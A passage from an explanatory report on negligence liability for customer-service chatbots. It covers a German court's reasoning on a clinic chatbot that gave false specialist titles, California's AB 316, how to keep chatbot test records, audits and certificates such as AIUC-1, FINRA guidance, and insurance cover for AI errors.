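The Hamm court also explained why Aesthetify would have lost under rules that require only reasonable precautions. The court did not need this reasoning to reach its result, so other judges may give it less weight. The reasoning is still one of the clearest judicial statements of what a company should check before it launches a chatbot.

Under those rules, a business's duties depend on how likely the harm is, how important the threatened interest is, what the business gains, and how much effort prevention would take. The court applied them in four steps:

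1. People considering a cosmetic procedure particularly want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years.
2. Aesthetify knew this, because it advertised other doctors' specialist titles on its website. It had denied doing so and admitted it only eight days before the hearing.
3. A careful operator would therefore have expected customers to ask the chatbot about its famous directors' titles, and would have realised that it might hallucinate the answer.
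4. Aesthetify easily stopped the false answers after the complaint, so it could reasonably have done so before launch.

The court added that businesses in healthcare must meet especially strict standards, because mistakes there can have serious consequences.

The fourth step looks weak without the first three, because a false answer is hard to find before launch among thousands of possible ones. The first three steps largely solve this problem by identifying a question that the clinic should have tried. The chatbot gave a false answer to all three versions of that question on the same day, so a tester would probably have noticed the problem within minutes.

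The reasoning suggests a practical test: would a careful operator have tried this question before launch? A company should try a question if many customers will ask it or if a wrong answer could do serious harm. At the furniture shop, the test gives these results:

| Customer's question | Should the shop have tried it? |
|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a sofa? | Yes, customers ask it every day and a wrong answer costs them money |
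| Can I return a mattress I've opened? | Yes, because the policy has an exception that the chatbot could easily miss |
| Does this chest of drawers need fixing to the wall? | Yes, even if few people ask, because a child could die |
| Has the upholsterer in Mill Street been convicted of fraud? | Not this exact question, but the shop should have checked that the chatbot declines questions about named people |
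| Can I return a chair bought with a voucher from a shop you took over in 2019? | Probably not, until a customer complains |

The shop could not defend itself by saying that nobody predicted the customer's exact words. The Hamm court asked whether Aesthetify should have expected questions on the subject. However, the court did not say how many times a company must test each question, which matters because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

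### What AB 316 leaves to the defendant

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but still allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Test records can be relevant to all three.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, illustrates this with an imaginary maker of navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips recommended safety steps and doesn't adequately test how the software handles construction zones. A car then comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The company is negligent because it failed to test the software in conditions it should have foreseen, and the pedestrian does not have to explain why the software made the car accelerate.

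On causation, the shop can argue that the customer would have hired the van whatever the chatbot told her. It can also argue that proper testing would not have caught the error. A tester who asks the question 20 times has only about a 2% chance of seeing the false answer if the chatbot gives it once in every 1,000 conversations (1 − 0.999^20), but will almost certainly see it if the chatbot gives it half the time. A shop that never tested the question will struggle to show how often the chatbot gave the false answer, unless its logs contain enough similar conversations.

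Good testing records can help either side argue over whether a false answer was foreseeable. If the shop asked the chatbot about return periods hundreds of times and got no false answers, it can say that it had no reason to expect one. If it got several and launched the chatbot anyway, the customer will use the records to argue that the shop should have expected more.

Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility among everyone whose carelessness contributed to the loss. If the van cost $80 and the court finds the customer 25% responsible because she ignored a clear link to the policy, she recovers $60. The legislative analysis suggests that the fault of other companies would also reduce what the injured person recovers. That probably overstates the benefit to the shop, because for financial losses California generally allows a claimant to collect the full amount from any one of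 the companies at fault, which must then seek contribution from the others. The shop's test results would help it show that the vendor's search component, rather than an outdated policy page, caused the error.

### What a useful record contains

A certificate of "95% accuracy" is poor evidence if nobody can tell what the tester asked or which version answered. A useful entry in the shop's records might look like this:

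| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 3 March, with the exact model, system prompt, search settings and policy documents |
| Questions | 300 random customer questions and 40 high-risk ones, each asked five times |
| Pass marks, set on 20 February | 95% overall, and no false answers about wall fixings |
| Results | 97% overall, but wrong about opened mattresses in three of five runs |
| Decision | The service manager sends all mattress questions to staff until the shop corrects the documents |
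| Retest | 10 March, no errors in 50 runs of the mattress question |
| Evidence kept | Every answer, the passages the chatbot retrieved, and any tool calls |

The customer's lawyer will ask whether the shop tested the version of the chatbot that answered the customer, so the shop needs to record the version in its live logs as well as its test records. It also has to avoid claiming too much for a retest, because fifty correct runs are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

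The dates of the pass marks show whether the shop chose them before it saw the scores. IMDA accepts that a company may have good reasons to change a pass mark afterwards. The company might raise the mark because the errors were more harmful than expected, or lower it because it has added another safeguard. If the shop records the old mark, the new one and the reason, a judge can tell a sensible correction from an excuse for a bad result.

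When a test has no obvious pass mark, IMDA suggests comparing the chatbot with the staff it replaces, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. The comparison with staff is attractive in a negligence case, because the court will ask what reasonable care required. But matching the staff's average accuracy may not be enough for questions where mistakes are serious, because a chatbot can repeat the same error to hundreds of customers, while an employee who misremembers the return period might mislead three before a colleague corrects her.

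An average can also hide the failure that led to the lawsuit. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. IMDA notes that even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation. The shop's records should show what it did about each such failure.

Finally, the records should include every test, not just the last one. Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 94% and the pass mark is 95% on 300 random questions. The chatbot has about a 28% chance of passing by luck. If the shop changes nothing and keeps testing with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is about 80%. A court should be able to see any failed tests, because a single pass is much less impressive alongside four failures.

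### Records of known faults

A record of a chatbot's failures can help people who sue the company. If the shop's records show that the chatbot gave wrong answers about mattresses in March and that nobody acted, a customer misled in June has a strong negligence claim.

Not testing is still a poor solution, because courts ask what a company should have known as well as what it knew. The Hamm court thought the risk of false titles should have been obvious to Aesthetify before anyone complained. A shop that was careful but kept no records would also have nothing to show a court. Failing to decide what to do about a known fault damages the shop most. It can avoid this by correcting the answer, blocking the subject, sending the question to staff, or recording why it considers the risk acceptable.

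Leaving a fault alone is sometimes reasonable. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. It treats a company as careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose 40 customers a month ask about opened mattresses, the chatbot misleads half of them, and a quarter of those hire a van for $80. The expected loss is 40 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $80, or $400 a month. If an employee can correct the page in an hour, the shop has no excuse for leaving it. It might reasonably accept an error that costs customers $20 a year and would cost $5,000 to fix. The formula is less useful for the chest of drawers, because few courts would want to hear a shop argue that a warning would have cost more than the loss from a child's death.

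The shop should not hesitate to repair a fault after an accident, at least in the United States. American courts generally don't allow a claimant to prove negligence by pointing to a later repair, because that would discourage repairs. In Germany, the Hamm court used Aesthetify's repair as evidence that the company could easily have acted earlier. But Aesthetify would have been much worse off if its chatbot had kept giving false answers.

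Some companies ask their lawyers to commission the tests, hoping to keep the results confidential. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and American law gives some protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an employee saw the chatbot answer a question wrongly, telling the company's lawyer does not make the failure secret.

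Records of routine tests before launch are ordinary business records, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The court thought the bank would have obtained a similar report without any litigation. A company usually can't rely on good test results as proof of care while withholding the bad ones. A more realistic approach is to keep the lawyer's advice about the results separate from the results, and to expect that a court may see the results.

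### Internal tests, audits and certificates

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | What the shop knew about its own chatbot and what it did after each change | The shop chose the questions and marked the answers |
| Independent audit | How the chatbot performed on a particular date, in an outsider's view | The shop pays the auditor and may restrict access |
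| Certificate | That a particular product met a published standard when the auditor tested it | It may not cover the shop's documents, settings or tools |

Internal tests are probably the most useful evidence of continuing care, because only the shop or its vendor can test after every small change. An independent audit is more persuasive about the results, but an outside tester is not necessarily a good one. Participants in the AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot asked for a system to accredit testers. Most of the testing firms used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about their methods. An auditor who won't explain in court how they reached their score will be a weak witness.

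AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is one of the newer certificates. The start-up behind it combines standards, audits and insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that its independent auditors try to make agents hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* gives the number of adversarial scenarios as more than 5,000. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists prompt injection and weak escalation controls among the customer service risks AIUC-1 addresses, so the standard covers much of what could go wrong at the shop.

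Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the AIUC-1 audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Documentation alone can satisfy some requirements that involve judgement. Zeltser distinguishes AIUC-1 from ISO 42001, an international standard under which auditors certify how an organisation manages AI. A company could have excellent procedures under that standard and still run a chatbot that gives the wrong return period.

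A vendor's certificate has a similar gap. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Its platform runs more than three million agents for customer support and other work, and no certificate for the platform can show that each customer has supplied a correct returns policy. A shop that relied on the certificate could say that it chose its vendor carefully, but it would still have to explain why nobody tested the chatbot's answers about returns.

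An organisation that sets a standard and sells insurance to those who meet it may have a conflict of interest. It has a reason to be strict, because failures by certified agents lead to claims, but it also gains customers by issuing more certificates. A court should therefore look at the test results behind the certificate.

### What financial regulators expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. The report greatly expanded the previous year's discussion of generative AI and covered the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

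In *GenAI*, a chapter of its report, the regulator FINRA suggests that firms test for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and keep comprehensive documentation. After launch, firms might store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check for errors or bias. For agents, FINRA suggests also tracking actions and decisions. A company would want almost the same records in a lawsuit.

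FINRA presents most of this as practices to consider, but its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping are binding. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a communication with the public, both of which firms must review and retain. A broker therefore has to keep its chatbot's logs. FINRA has no authority over a furniture shop, but a customer's lawyer could cite its report as evidence of what careful companies do, and the shop could fairly reply that selling furniture requires less supervision than selling securities.

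### What insurers will cover

In April 2025, Armilla, a start-up that sells AI insurance, announced a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer (Armilla, 2025). The policy covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI system underperforms. The announcement mentions hallucinations and critical errors, but a single mistake is not enough to trigger a payment. In *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted, the company gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected.

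On that description, the policy mainly insures against deterioration. If the shop's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month and stays 95% accurate, the insurer expected its 2,500 monthly errors, so they would not trigger the cover. The shop also needs reliable accuracy measurements from the start of the policy and from the time of the loss. By the sample-size formula for bias audits, about 140 random questions in each test give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%. The same chance of detecting a fall to 92% would take more than 1,000 questions in each test.

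Ordinary business insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, its *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, a category that normally includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader version that also excludes bodily injury and property damage. If the shop's policy included the broader version, the shop could be uninsured against claims from both the upholsterer falsely accused of fraud and the parent whose child was hurt by an unsecured chest of drawers.

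The customer who paid for a useless van lost only money, and general liability insurance usually doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway. The shop would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from faulty services or advice. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too. Even a policy without an exclusion may cover only a small amount. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might limit AI-related claims to $25,000.

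Some insurers in Britain now expressly include AI in their policies, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Not all insurers require detailed testing. Testudo, another specialist at Lloyd's, designed a policy for companies that use other firms' AI, including customer service chatbots, and promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the insurance easier to buy, but it gives the shop less evidence of care if a customer sues. The shop should use its test records to answer any questions the insurer asks about known faults, because an insurer that discovers a concealed fault may refuse to pay.
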